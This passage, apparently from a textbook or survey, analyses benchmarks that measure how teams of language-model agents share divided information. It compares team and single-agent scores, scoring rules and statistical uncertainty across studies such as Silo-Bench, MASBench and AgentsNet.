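*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 32 kinds of puzzle, using 11 models and teams of two agents. Teams scored 28% lower on average than the single agent. Giving one agent both shares side by side lowered the score by only 0.026 to 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 80 to 86% of the gap appeared only when the agent had to work with a partner. The models could combine two partial descriptions well enough, so most of the loss came from having to do it through conversation.

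The gap between a single agent and a team is informative only if the single agent does well. If the single agent solves 5% of the tasks and the team solves 4%, the gap is only one point, even if the agents communicate badly. Sun and colleagues therefore chose puzzles that one agent can usually solve, and they treat the results for the two puzzles that missed this target as exploratory.

The gap can also be negative. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than the single agent with all the facts on puzzles such as scheduling and seating. This can happen because real models aren't perfect. A perfect single agent could write the whole discussion itself and give the same answer, so it would never do worse than a team.

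Comparing a team with a single agent is misleading if the team as a whole has less information. In a programming experiment in *The Specification Gap* (2026), a single agent normally saw the code that sets up a program's data, but the two agents in a team did not. To separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of the missing code, the researchers tested both the single agent and the team with and without it on 50 tasks. The table shows average pass rates, with the second row calculated from the reported effects.

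| | Setup code visible | Setup code hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.3% |

The score falls 31 points, from 72.3% for a single agent that can see the code to 41.3% when the work is split between two agents and the code is hidden. Coordination can't explain the whole drop, because hiding the code lowers even a single agent's score by 11.2 points. Splitting the work lowers the score by 15.7 points even when both agents can see the code. The remaining 4.1 points are lost only when both changes are made together.

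### Two half maps of the same maze

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design that Sun and colleagues later extended. Two agents solve a 6 × 6 maze in which about 30% of the cells are walls. As in Shi and colleagues' mazes, each agent gets a map that shows about half of the cells, and the two maps together show them all. The agents have to agree on every move from the start to the goal, with at most 50 turns.

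The researchers tested 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier, in three settings: one agent with the full map, one agent with both half maps, and two copies of the same model with half a map each. Each model completed 100 runs per setting. The single agent could review its route once before submitting it.

The main score gives credit for progress:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a - b}{a}$$

Here $a$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and $b$ is the distance from the agents' last valid position to the goal. If the shortest path has eight steps and the agents hit a wall two steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. If they wander into a dead end ten steps from the goal, they score −0.25.

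Half of the 32 models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse with two half maps, and nearly all did worse as a pair. The results below show the share of mazes that some of the pairs finished.

| Model paired with its own copy | Average score | Mazes finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
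| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 5% |

GPT-4.1-mini pairs got more than a third of the way through the mazes on average but finished almost none. Models can also rank differently on progress and completion. The o3 pairs made slightly more progress than the Gemini-2.5-Pro pairs but finished fewer mazes.

Performance fell especially far for small models made by distillation (training a model to imitate a larger one), such as GPT-5-nano. Grok-3-mini, which its developer reportedly built as a small model from the start, did far better than the larger Grok-3.

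The pairs differed from the single agent in more than what information each agent had. They had to agree on each step, whereas the single agent could plan the whole route before answering. All the prompts also included a statement that the game was timed and an instruction to hurry, which may have hurt pairs more because they first had to agree on how to describe the maze. The turn limit probably had little effect, since most conversations ended after 20 to 40 messages.

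### Coordinates and opening messages

In one failed run, two Grok-3 agents read the same coordinates differently. One agent wrote the row first, so its (1,2) meant row 1, column 2, which is open. Its partner put the column first and took (1,2) to mean row 2, column 1, which is a wall. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same in both systems, so nothing revealed the misunderstanding at first. A designer who doesn't want to test for this problem can state the coordinate system in the prompt.

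The better pairs tended to settle such questions early. In the opening messages Davidson and colleagues print, o3 defines its coordinates, asks for missing cells and suggests a move, while GPT-4.1-mini explains only what the map symbols mean. The researchers also had language models label 50 runs from each of 53 pairings for whether the agents shared their maps, merged them and agreed on the start and goal. Pairings that did more of this scored higher (correlation 0.69). Runs in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for the rest. Stronger models did more of both, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that sharing maps caused the success. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for model strength, but they warn that an unmeasured factor could still explain part of it.

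When the two agents were different models, it often mattered which one spoke first.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger model first | Weaker model first |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.54 | 0.58 |

In one conversation that GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's style and planned only the next move. Gemini-2.5-Pro may have done poorly as an opener because its messages were very short. The weaker but wordier Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 0.71 when it opened a conversation with Flash-Lite.

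The advantage may be specific to mazes. Sun and colleagues paired GPT-4.1-nano with three stronger models on their 32 puzzles. Changing which model opened moved the average by at most 0.01 for the pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The pair with GPT-5 averaged 0.756 when GPT-4.1-nano opened and 0.706 when GPT-5 did. A benchmark with mixed teams should therefore run both orders.

Davidson and colleagues then let o3 open a conversation and replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model after a fixed number of turns. A single message from o3 substantially raised the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. When two weak agents started and o3 replaced one of them, o3 helped less the later it took over.

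They attribute the benefit of the opening message to its clear coordinates, and point out that o3 couldn't have given away the solution because it had seen only half the map. But the message they print contains all of that half, so its reader has all the information at once, much like the single agent with two half maps. Testing a message written by a program, with the half map but no coordinate system or suggested move, would show how much of the gain comes from the map alone.

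### Using a model to read the answers

The agents could write in any format, so a program couldn't read their routes directly. Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 extract the agreed moves and the coordinate system from each conversation. A program then checked the route against the maze under many possible coordinate systems, to give the agents the most favourable interpretation. This is safer than asking a model whether the agents succeeded, because the model only has to extract the agents' answer and the program decides whether it is correct.

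To check the grader, they reran GPT-4.1 on a sample of conversations and also ran o3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. For single agents, the three models agreed almost perfectly on which runs had succeeded (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.91). For pairs, kappa was 0.77. At least one grader disagreed with GPT-4.1's original verdict on 29% of the pair runs it had counted as successes, but on only 5% of those it had counted as failures.

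The average score hardly changed when the researchers used the majority verdict of the three graders, so the choice of grader does not explain the gap between single agents and pairs. But individual verdicts are less reliable for pairs than for single agents, and a designer who checks the grader only on single-agent answers would miss this.

Some errors came from the grading program. GPT-5 sometimes wrote positions as "r1c2", which the program didn't recognise, and the researchers found no mistakes by the model when they read its supposed failures. Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore. The rules didn't clearly forbid this, but the program counted it as a failure, so the model's average of 0.48 is probably too low. The best models' failures are worth reading by hand, because a larger share of them will be grading errors.

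### Menus and work plans with a known optimum

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 180 tasks, 60 in each of three groups. A solver can compute the best possible decision for each task.

In the numeric menu tasks, two agents choose dishes for two guests. Each agent knows part of the stock of ingredients and how much one guest values each dish. In the semantic menu tasks, the agents read incomplete descriptions of both guests, including their allergies and favourite cuisines, and have to estimate how much each guest values each dish. In the allocation tasks, three agents divide up ten jobs. Each agent has its own resources, such as time, and sees part of a common budget. One agent leads and makes the final decision.

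For the menus, let $x_j$ be 1 if dish $j$ is on the menu and 0 otherwise. With $c_j$ for the dish's total value to the guests, $A_{ij}$ for the amount of ingredient $i$ it needs and $S_i$ for the stock, the solver finds

$$\max \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_j A_{ij} x_j \le S_i \ \text{ for every ingredient } i.$$

Here is a small invented case. One agent knows that there are four eggs, and the other knows that there are three tomatoes.

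| Dish | Eggs | Tomatoes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omelette | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Shakshuka | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Salad | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The best menu is the omelette and the salad, worth 11. A team that serves only shakshuka gets 6/11 of the maximum, or 55 out of 100. The omelette and the shakshuka would be worth 13 but need five eggs, so that menu is invalid and scores zero.

The agents could discuss the task for up to six rounds. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' hidden reasoning to save tokens and keep the comparison fair, but the prompts still asked for written reasoning. The single agent received all the information already merged and answered once. The table gives average scores without tools, with the team first and the single agent second.

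| Model | Numeric menus | Semantic menus | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 55.95 / 90.67 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.6 / 91.5 | 30.1 / 81.3 | 55.2 / 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 teams scored almost as high as a single agent on the numeric menus but 34.7 points lower on the semantic ones, a relative loss of 0.38. Only 60% of the teams' semantic menus were valid, compared with all of the single agent's. Since invalid menus score zero, the valid ones must have averaged about 93, slightly more than the single agent's average. The valid menus may have come from easier tasks, but the loss clearly came from menus that needed more ingredients than the agents had.

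Wang and colleagues also report a score with partial credit. For an invalid menu, a program keeps dishes that are feasible together, then multiplies their share of the maximum value by the share of the original dishes it kept. In the example above, keeping only the omelette gives 7/11 × 1/2, or 32 points. With partial credit, GPT-5.1's gap on the semantic menus shrinks from 34.7 points to 10.8, and its teams overtake GLM-4.7's (79.9 against 67.0). The better score depends on the use, because a cook can drop a dish when the eggs run out, but an invalid plan may be useless in other tasks.

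In another condition, a solver suggested the best decision given what the agent currently believed about the stock or budget. This helped some teams a lot. DeepSeek-V3.2's allocation score rose from 53.5 to 80.6, but GPT-5.1's fell from 80.3 to 76.1 because its teams never adopted the solver's last suggestion unchanged. Those suggestions would have scored 96.7.

In one printed conversation, the agents abandoned a good plan suggested by the solver. The three agents saw 63, 74 and 204 units of ingredients, so the team had 341. Two of them mistook their own share for the team's total and rejected the plan because they thought it used too much. The leader then gave in and chose a smaller plan. Agents with a calculation tool therefore still need to communicate, since the tool can't help them if they misunderstand how much they have together.

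### Why some teams beat the single agent

On the allocation tasks, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini teams scored higher than the single agent, even though the single agent had all the information. The differences in the table are small enough to be noise. But with tools, GPT-4.1-mini teams scored 68.0 against the single agent's 44.8, and Qwen3-30B teams scored 60.0 against 36.2. Chance would rarely produce differences this large.

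Wang and colleagues think discussion gives agents a chance to correct mistakes. In one example, a single agent worked out that three jobs would take a worker seven hours when only six were available, then assigned all three anyway. When the team discussed the same task, the worker rejected a plan that exceeded its limits.

To test this explanation, they gave every member of a team all the information and let the agents discuss it as usual.

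| Model (allocation, no tools) | Single agent | Team, everyone has all the facts | Team, facts divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 87.8 | 53.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 55.0 | 49.7 |

For GLM-4.7, discussion added 21.0 points and dividing the facts took away 19.4. These effects nearly cancel, so the ordinary coordination gap, which compares only the first and last columns, is close to zero. A small or negative gap therefore doesn't prove that agents share information well. Where discussion helps this much, a fully informed team is a better comparison for measuring how much dividing the facts lowers the score.

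Some of the gain from discussion could come from extra computation, since several agents working for six rounds have many more chances to notice a mistake than one agent that answers once. A fairer comparison would give the single agent a similar budget, as He and colleagues did on HiddenBench, or at least a chance to review its answer. Sun and colleagues found that one such review changed GPT-4o-mini's score by +0.006, GPT-5's by −0.001 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by +0.046. Leaving out the review would narrow the gap where the review raises the single agent's score, although Sun and colleagues write that it would, if anything, widen the gap. Either way, the effect is small for these models and puzzles.

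### One answer or several

If every agent gives an answer, the designer has to turn those answers into one score. Suppose five agents each have the same chance of being right and their errors are independent.

| Each agent's chance of being right | Average share correct | Majority correct | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 33% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 1% |

Scoring five agents by majority vote gives a higher score than their individual average if they are usually right, and a lower one if they are usually wrong. Requiring all five to be right is far stricter. Agents tend to agree after a discussion, so the individual average, the majority-vote score and the all-correct score move closer together.

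The scoring rule can make a team score lower than a single agent even when no information was lost. Suppose five agents all have the full facts and each is right 80% of the time, independently. If the benchmark requires all five to be correct, the team succeeds about 33% of the time, compared with 80% for the single agent, which gives a relative cost of 0.59. Silo-Bench counts a task as solved only if every agent is right, which makes sense when each agent has to act on the answer. A designer who uses this rule should also apply it to a team whose agents all have the full facts.

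When a group gives a single final answer, the result depends on who gives it. In some of TeamGym's conditions, a separate model reads the discussion and decides. Park and colleagues found that speaking in turn worked better than having everyone respond at once when the deciding model was the same Qwen3 model as the participants, but worse when it was GPT-5.5. The decision-maker should therefore stay the same across conditions, and a designer who wants to know what the participants understood should ask them separately.

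### How many runs are enough

With 100 independent runs and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points. A coordination gap is less certain than either of its two scores, because the errors add up:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{full}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{team}}^2}$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (SE) on each side of the estimate. For GPT-5.1's semantic menus, the standard errors are 1.37 and 6.25, so the gap is 34.7 ± 12.5 points. For GLM-4.7 on allocation without tools, the team's lead is 1.6 ± 14.5 points, which is compatible with a large advantage for either side.

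If the team and the single agent attempt the same tasks, the designer can subtract one score from the other on each task and calculate the interval from the differences. This usually gives a narrower interval, because a hard task tends to lower both scores.

Ten runs on each of 65 tasks give 650 results, but these are weaker evidence about other tasks than results from 650 different tasks would be. The interval should allow for this. One way is to bootstrap whole tasks, which means repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks, with repeats allowed within a set, and recalculating the gap each time. The same method works for the relative cost. Sun and colleagues avoid much of the problem by generating a new version of the puzzle for each of their 50 runs.

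A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring runs that reach the limit on exchanges. Sun and colleagues stopped runs at 50 exchanges and scored them on the best answer proposed by then. About 4% of completed team runs reached that limit, and leaving them out lowered the average relative loss only from 28.1% to 27.4%. But 14% of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's runs reached it, so the rule can affect one model's result more than the average.

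## Making the task harder and reading how accuracy falls

If every model passes a benchmark, or every model fails it, it is hard to tell from the scores which model is better, so designers build tasks at several levels of difficulty. The drop in accuracy between levels can also show what agents find hard, as long as the levels differ in only one respect.

Suppose three agents hold 400 sales figures each and have to report the total. A designer can make this harder in four ways:

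- **More agents:** split the same 1,200 figures among twelve agents.
- **More facts to combine:** give each of the three agents 1,600 figures.
- **More required communication:** ask for the median. For the total, each agent can send one subtotal, but finding a median takes several exchanges.
- **Fewer acceptable answers:** accept only the exact total, where before anything within 5% would do.

If the designer makes two of these changes at once and accuracy drops, nobody can tell which one caused it. The three Schedule levels of InformativeBench have this problem, because the question, the metric and the number of people all change across the levels.

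Another way to require more communication is to make a question depend on a chain of lookups, such as "In which city does the manager of Ana's dentist live?" The team has to find the dentist before it can look up the manager, and the manager before the city. According to *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025), the communication needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, and in the worst case adding agents doesn't shorten the work. A designer can therefore increase the communication needed by lengthening the chain, without changing the agents or the stored facts.

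Accuracy can also fall even when agents communicate just as well as before. Suppose an answer needs $n$ private facts and each independently reaches the team with probability 0.8. All of them arrive with probability $0.8^n$, which is 51% for three facts, 41% for four and 21% for seven. Only a steeper fall would suggest that the agents themselves do worse in larger teams.

### Silo-Bench: 30 tasks and up to 100 agents

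Silo-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, varies the required communication and the number of agents. Its 30 tasks are based on programming exercises, with ten tasks at each of three levels.

| Level | Who needs to exchange data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Everyone with one collector | Maximum, majority vote, average |
| II | Mainly neighbours in a line | Running totals, moving average |
| III | Potentially everyone with everyone | Sorting, matrix multiplication |

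With $N$ agents, the number of messages needed grows in proportion to $N$ on Levels I and II. The two levels differ mostly in which agents have to talk to each other. On Level III, the number grows faster, between $N \log N$ and $N^2$.

Teams have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, which communicate by direct message, broadcast or shared files for up to 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues tested three open models from 2025 (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B). They ran every combination once, for 1,620 runs in total.

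In the running-totals task, as in the maximum task, a generator program gives each agent an equally long list of random whole numbers. Three agents might get these lists:

| Agent | Its list | Sum of its list | Its correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1, 7 | 12 | 4, 5, 12 |
| 1 | 2, 5, 3 | 10 | 14, 19, 22 |
| 2 | 6, 0, 8 | 14 | 28, 28, 36 |

Each number in the answer is the sum of everything up to that position, including the earlier agents' lists. Agent 0 can compute its part alone. It sends its total, 12, to agent 1, which adds 12 to its own running totals and sends the new total, 22, to agent 2. That takes two messages and two rounds. The agents could also all broadcast their sums at once, which takes more messages but only one round. In a run with 20 DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, most messages went to immediate neighbours, but the agents also sent many unnecessary ones.

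In Silo-Bench, adding agents also adds facts. The generator keeps each agent's list the same length, so a team of 100 has fifty times as much data as a team of two.

### How success fell with level and team size

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with an average success rate of 36.9%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B with 8.2%. The best way for agents to communicate depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly better with broadcasts than with direct messages (40.4% against 38.9%), while GPT-OSS-120B did better with direct messages (20.3% against 14.4%).

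DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 62% on Level I, 35% on Level II and 12% on Level III. The table divides these results by team size.

| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 61.7% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 72.0% | 55.3% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 14.3% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues define a run as successful only if every agent is right, but these percentages seem to be the average share of agents that were right. DeepSeek-V3.1 attempted each task six times per communication method, so pass-or-fail results would be multiples of a sixth, but the published results for single tasks include 52% and 99%. The zeros on Level III therefore mean that no agent answered correctly.

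The single-agent baseline, in which one agent has all the data, shows how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the extra data. Liu and colleagues publish it only for GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell below gives the single agent's result first and the team's second.

| Data for | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 96.7 / 82.0% | 90.0 / 62.0% | 80.0 / 41.0% |
| 5 agents | 93.3 / 65.0% | 70.0 / 47.0% | 73.3 / 22.0% |
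| 10 agents | 76.7 / 51.3% | 73.3 / 22.0% | 60.0 / 9.0% |
| 20 agents | 63.3 / 48.0% | 36.7 / 14.0% | 43.3 / 7.0% |
| 50 agents | 33.3 / 18.0% | 30.0 / 6.0% | 26.7 / 0.0% |
| 100 agents | 20.0 / 10.0% | 13.3 / 5.0% | 10.0 / 0.0% |

The single agent also gets much worse as the data grows. On Level III, its success rate falls from 80.0% in the two-agent version to 26.7% in the fifty-agent version. If the team's success rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have dropped from 41% to about 14%. It dropped to zero, so working in a larger team also hurt performance, but much of the fall comes from harder problems.

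On Level I, the coordination gap shrinks from 14.7 points with two agents to 10.0 with a hundred, while the relative coordination cost rises from 0.15 to 0.50. A designer could claim that large teams coordinate better than small ones by reporting only the gap, or that they coordinate worse by reporting only the relative cost.

The team scores in this table don't match Liu and colleagues' main results. Two-agent teams average 61.7% across the three levels in the table, but 34.4% in the main results for the same model and team size. With the lower figure, the relative loss in accuracy at two agents would be about 0.61, twice what the table implies. The direction of the result is the same either way, but its size is uncertain.

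The single agent probably didn't fail because of the input's length. An average list takes up about 312 tokens, so a hundred lists come to roughly 31,000, a quarter of what these models can read at once. But the agents could only send and read messages, wait and submit an answer, so they had to sort or add up long lists of numbers in text, without a calculator or code. An agent that can run code would find many of these tasks easy once it had the data.

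Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3.1 teams did worse when one agent became an informal leader. On Level III, success was 0% with a leader and 33.3% without one. They think the leader received more data than it could handle. But they define a leader as an agent that receives more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. In a team of two, a leader must receive over three times as many messages as its partner, so most leaders probably appear in larger teams, which fail more often anyway.

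### Did the agents have the facts?

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but can't combine it into the right answer. Part of their evidence is that partial-credit scores are higher than success rates. On Level I, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 88.0% on partial credit and 62.0% on success. They interpret the difference as performance lost when agents combine information they have already communicated successfully.

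Partial credit can't show this because it measures how good the answer was, not what information had arrived. On Level I, it is the share of agents whose answers are close enough to the truth. On Level II, it is the share of numbers an agent got right in its own part of the answer. On Level III, it is based on the longest part of the answer that is in the correct order.

In the moving average task, which is Level II, suppose each agent holds ten numbers and has to average each number with the two before it. Only the first two averages need numbers from the previous agent, so an agent that receives no messages can still get eight out of ten right. It earns 80% partial credit but does not count as a success. By Liu and colleagues' interpretation, the agent communicated well and reasoned badly, although it lacked only two numbers from the previous agent.

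The score can also be misleading in the other direction. An agent that has received every number but makes one mistake in a long calculation may give an answer far from the correct one and get no credit.

Their analysis of the message logs is better evidence. A program checked whether each agent had heard from enough others before it answered, and two people reviewed a sample of runs. The published counts imply 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded and 148 failed. A failed run can have more than one problem.

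| Problem | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| An agent answered before it had enough data | 112 (76%) |
| Agents gave different answers | 90 (61%) |
| An agent had all the data but answered wrongly | 86 (58%) |

In more than half of the failed runs, at least one agent had all the data but answered wrongly. Answering too early was more common, though. In just 41 failed runs (28%), an agent with all the data answered wrongly and no agent answered too early. One agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after receiving data from only 28 agents, even though the prompt says that no single agent has enough information.

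Silo-Bench's rules make early answers more damaging. An agent that submits an answer leaves the run and receives no further messages, so a teammate that still needs its data can't request it. Letting agents revise their answers until the last round would show how many of these failures come from that rule.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 agents communicated by direct message, adding a planning round before the exchange raised their success rate from 39.9% to 47.2% on Level II and from 11.5% to 17.8% on Level III. This helped more than reminding agents of their permitted actions or suggesting that they keep shared notes.

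### MASBench: fewer slots, longer questions, bigger maps

*MASBench* has a simple and a complex version of each of three kinds of task. Only the two scheduling versions come close to differing in just one way.

In that task, five agents have to find a 20-minute meeting slot over five days without revealing their full calendars. A program generates random calendars, then adds ten-minute appointments until the intended number of common slots remains. Simple tasks have four or five possible slots, and complex ones have two or three. The number of agents and the length of the meeting stay the same.

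These are the success rates on 100 simple and 100 complex tasks.

| Model | Free discussion | With memory | With memory and a staged protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1 / 1% | 1 / 3% | 52 / 32% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 19 / 15% | 40 / 33% | 78 / 47% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 29 / 16% | 45 / 31% | 74 / 52% |
| Qwen-Plus | 16 / 11% | 51 / 29% | 69 / 58% |

Having fewer slots clearly hurt some models, such as Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with both aids. Qwen-Plus's drop from 69% to 58% could be chance, as its 95% interval is about ±13 points. GPT-5-nano's result in free discussion can't be used to judge the effect of having fewer slots, because an accuracy of 1% can fall almost no further.

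The number of slots is also a rough measure of difficulty, because slots can overlap. In one printed example with four slots, three lie in the same 40-minute gap, at 8:40, 8:50 and 9:00. An agent that suggests meeting around then has found three of the four at once. Counting separate gaps would be more precise, as would blocking one gap in an existing task and running the same calendars again.

The two aids had a larger effect than the number of slots. Across both versions, Qwen-Plus rose from 13.5% in free discussion to 40.0% with memory and 63.5% with memory and the staged protocol. With memory, each agent gets a list of its free periods, and the team keeps a record of proposed and rejected slots. In the staged protocol, agents first name the mornings, afternoons or evenings when they are free, then propose exact slots within those periods, then vote on every proposal.

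For Qwen-Plus, nearly all of memory's benefit came from keeping information between rounds. When agents kept the history but still had to work out their free time from a list of appointments, the team scored 39.5%. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, keeping the history raised success from 17.0% to 27.0%, and the full memory raised it to 36.5%. The researchers did not test the protocol without memory, so the protocol's separate effect is unknown.

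On one set of calendars, the team with memory alone found a slot that suited everyone, Day 4 at 8:00, but didn't recognise that it had agreed. Four agents voted yes and the fifth only repeated the time, so the team treated the slot as undecided until its five rounds ran out. With the protocol, all five agents voted for the same slot in round three.

The reasoning questions, which two agents answer from separate evidence, get harder in three ways at once. With $N_f$ needed facts, context length $L_c$ and answer length $L_a$, the difficulty score is

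$$10 N_f + \frac{L_c}{500} + \frac{L_a}{5}.$$

A question can therefore count as complex because it needs more facts, has more text around those facts or has a longer answer. Answer length can affect the score directly, because the score depends on how many words match the reference answer. A correct answer in different words also loses points. In free discussion, Qwen-Plus fell from 59.4 on simple questions to 48.6 on complex ones, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite fell from 59.5 to 33.8. The drops were smaller when agents had to label their messages as questions, replies or final answers: from 61.4 to 55.0 for Qwen-Plus and from 59.0 to 48.5 for Gemini.

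In the grid game, agents collect wood, sand and stone and carry them to warehouses, and each agent sees only the cells around it. The complex maps are larger and have more agents and more resources. Every model scored higher on the complex maps than on the simple ones, in every setting. Qwen-Plus with all the aids, for example, scored 64.9 on complex maps and 59.3 on simple ones. The extra agents and resources may have more than made up for the longer distances, but the results can't show whether they did, because all of these changed together.

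MASBench has no full-information baseline for its models. The game compares each team with a planning program that has access to the whole map, and in the meeting task a program has a list of all the valid slots, but neither shows what Qwen-Plus would score alone with all the information. During construction, a language model checked whether the key facts were enough to answer each reasoning question, which helps to remove bad questions but doesn't provide a baseline score for the tested models. The drops in score from simple to complex tasks could therefore reflect harder problems, worse teamwork or both.

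### HiddenBench with more agents

Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 teams gained less from discussion as they grew.

| Agents | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

They conclude that failures get worse as groups grow, but each of the three largest sizes has only five tasks. One unusually easy or hard task can move the average by up to 20 points, which may be why teams of six did better than teams of five.

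The tasks also differ for each team size, and every new agent brings one more private fact that the team needs. If each fact comes up with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example, accuracy would fall from 51% with three agents to 21% with seven, even if no agent became less likely to speak up. The result for seven agents is much lower than 21%, but with five tasks this is weak evidence that agents speak up less in larger teams. A better test would take tasks with, say, eight private facts and divide those facts among two, four or eight agents.

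Li and colleagues also suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus. Their evidence is the drop between 15 and 20 rounds, which comes from only three tasks and could be noise.

### AgentsNet: agents that can talk only to their neighbours

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSNET*, place agents in a network where each one knows and can message only its neighbours. The divided information is therefore the map of the network itself. There are five tasks:

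- **Colouring:** each agent joins one of a fixed number of groups, and no two neighbours may be in the same group.
- **Vertex cover:** the agents choose coordinators so that every pair of neighbours includes at least one, and no coordinator is unnecessary.
- **Matching:** the agents pair up with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain.
- **Leader election:** exactly one agent says that it is the leader.
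- **Consensus:** all agents choose the same number, either 0 or 1.

A run counts as solved only if the whole network gets it right. The results are for four of the ten models, averaged over networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents.

| Model | Colouring | Vertex cover | Matching | Leader | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 73% | 75% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 40% | 55% | 96% | 100% |
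| o4-mini | 22% | 27% | 33% | 92% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 8% | 18% | 19% | 69% |

The better models almost always solved consensus, but they may have needed little communication to do so. Copies of the same model with nearly the same prompt might all choose 0 by default, and running the task without messages would show how often that happens. In colouring, the same default is a problem because neighbours have to choose differently.

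All agents write their messages at the same time, which makes conflicts harder to resolve. In one colouring run, several Gemini 2.5 Pro agents noticed that too many of them had chosen Group 2. They moved to Group 3 together and were in conflict again.

Grötschla and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents. Success fell gradually as the networks grew, and was close to zero on all five tasks at 100 agents. For colouring, much of this fall could come from strict scoring, since a single conflict fails the whole network. If each pair of neighbours avoided a conflict 98% of the time, independently of the other pairs, a network with 30 pairs would succeed 55% of the time, and one with 200 pairs less than 2% of the time.

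Partial credit doesn't solve this problem. In colouring, it is the share of neighbouring pairs whose agents choose different groups. If the best-connected agent has four neighbours, there are five groups, and agents that choose at random avoid a conflict in 80% of pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku also averaged 80%. GPT-4.1 mini got 58%, which is worse than random choice would do on any of these networks. Grötschla and colleagues warn about this and use the share of fully solved runs as their main score.

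### AsymPuzl: more pieces, same accuracy

In AsymPuzl, by Cadet and colleagues, Alice knows the order of the shapes in a row and Bob knows the colour of each shape. Both have to work out the complete row. The puzzle size varies, but the team always has two agents. Each percentage below comes from 30 puzzles.

| Model | 3 pieces | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
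| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 4.0 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 63.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 sent its whole view at once and solved 29 of the 30 largest puzzles within two turns. Claude 3.5 and Llama also sent their whole view at once on small puzzles, but on larger ones they asked about a few shapes at a time. Because of this change in approach, larger puzzles took them more messages, and mistakes in one message carried over into the next.

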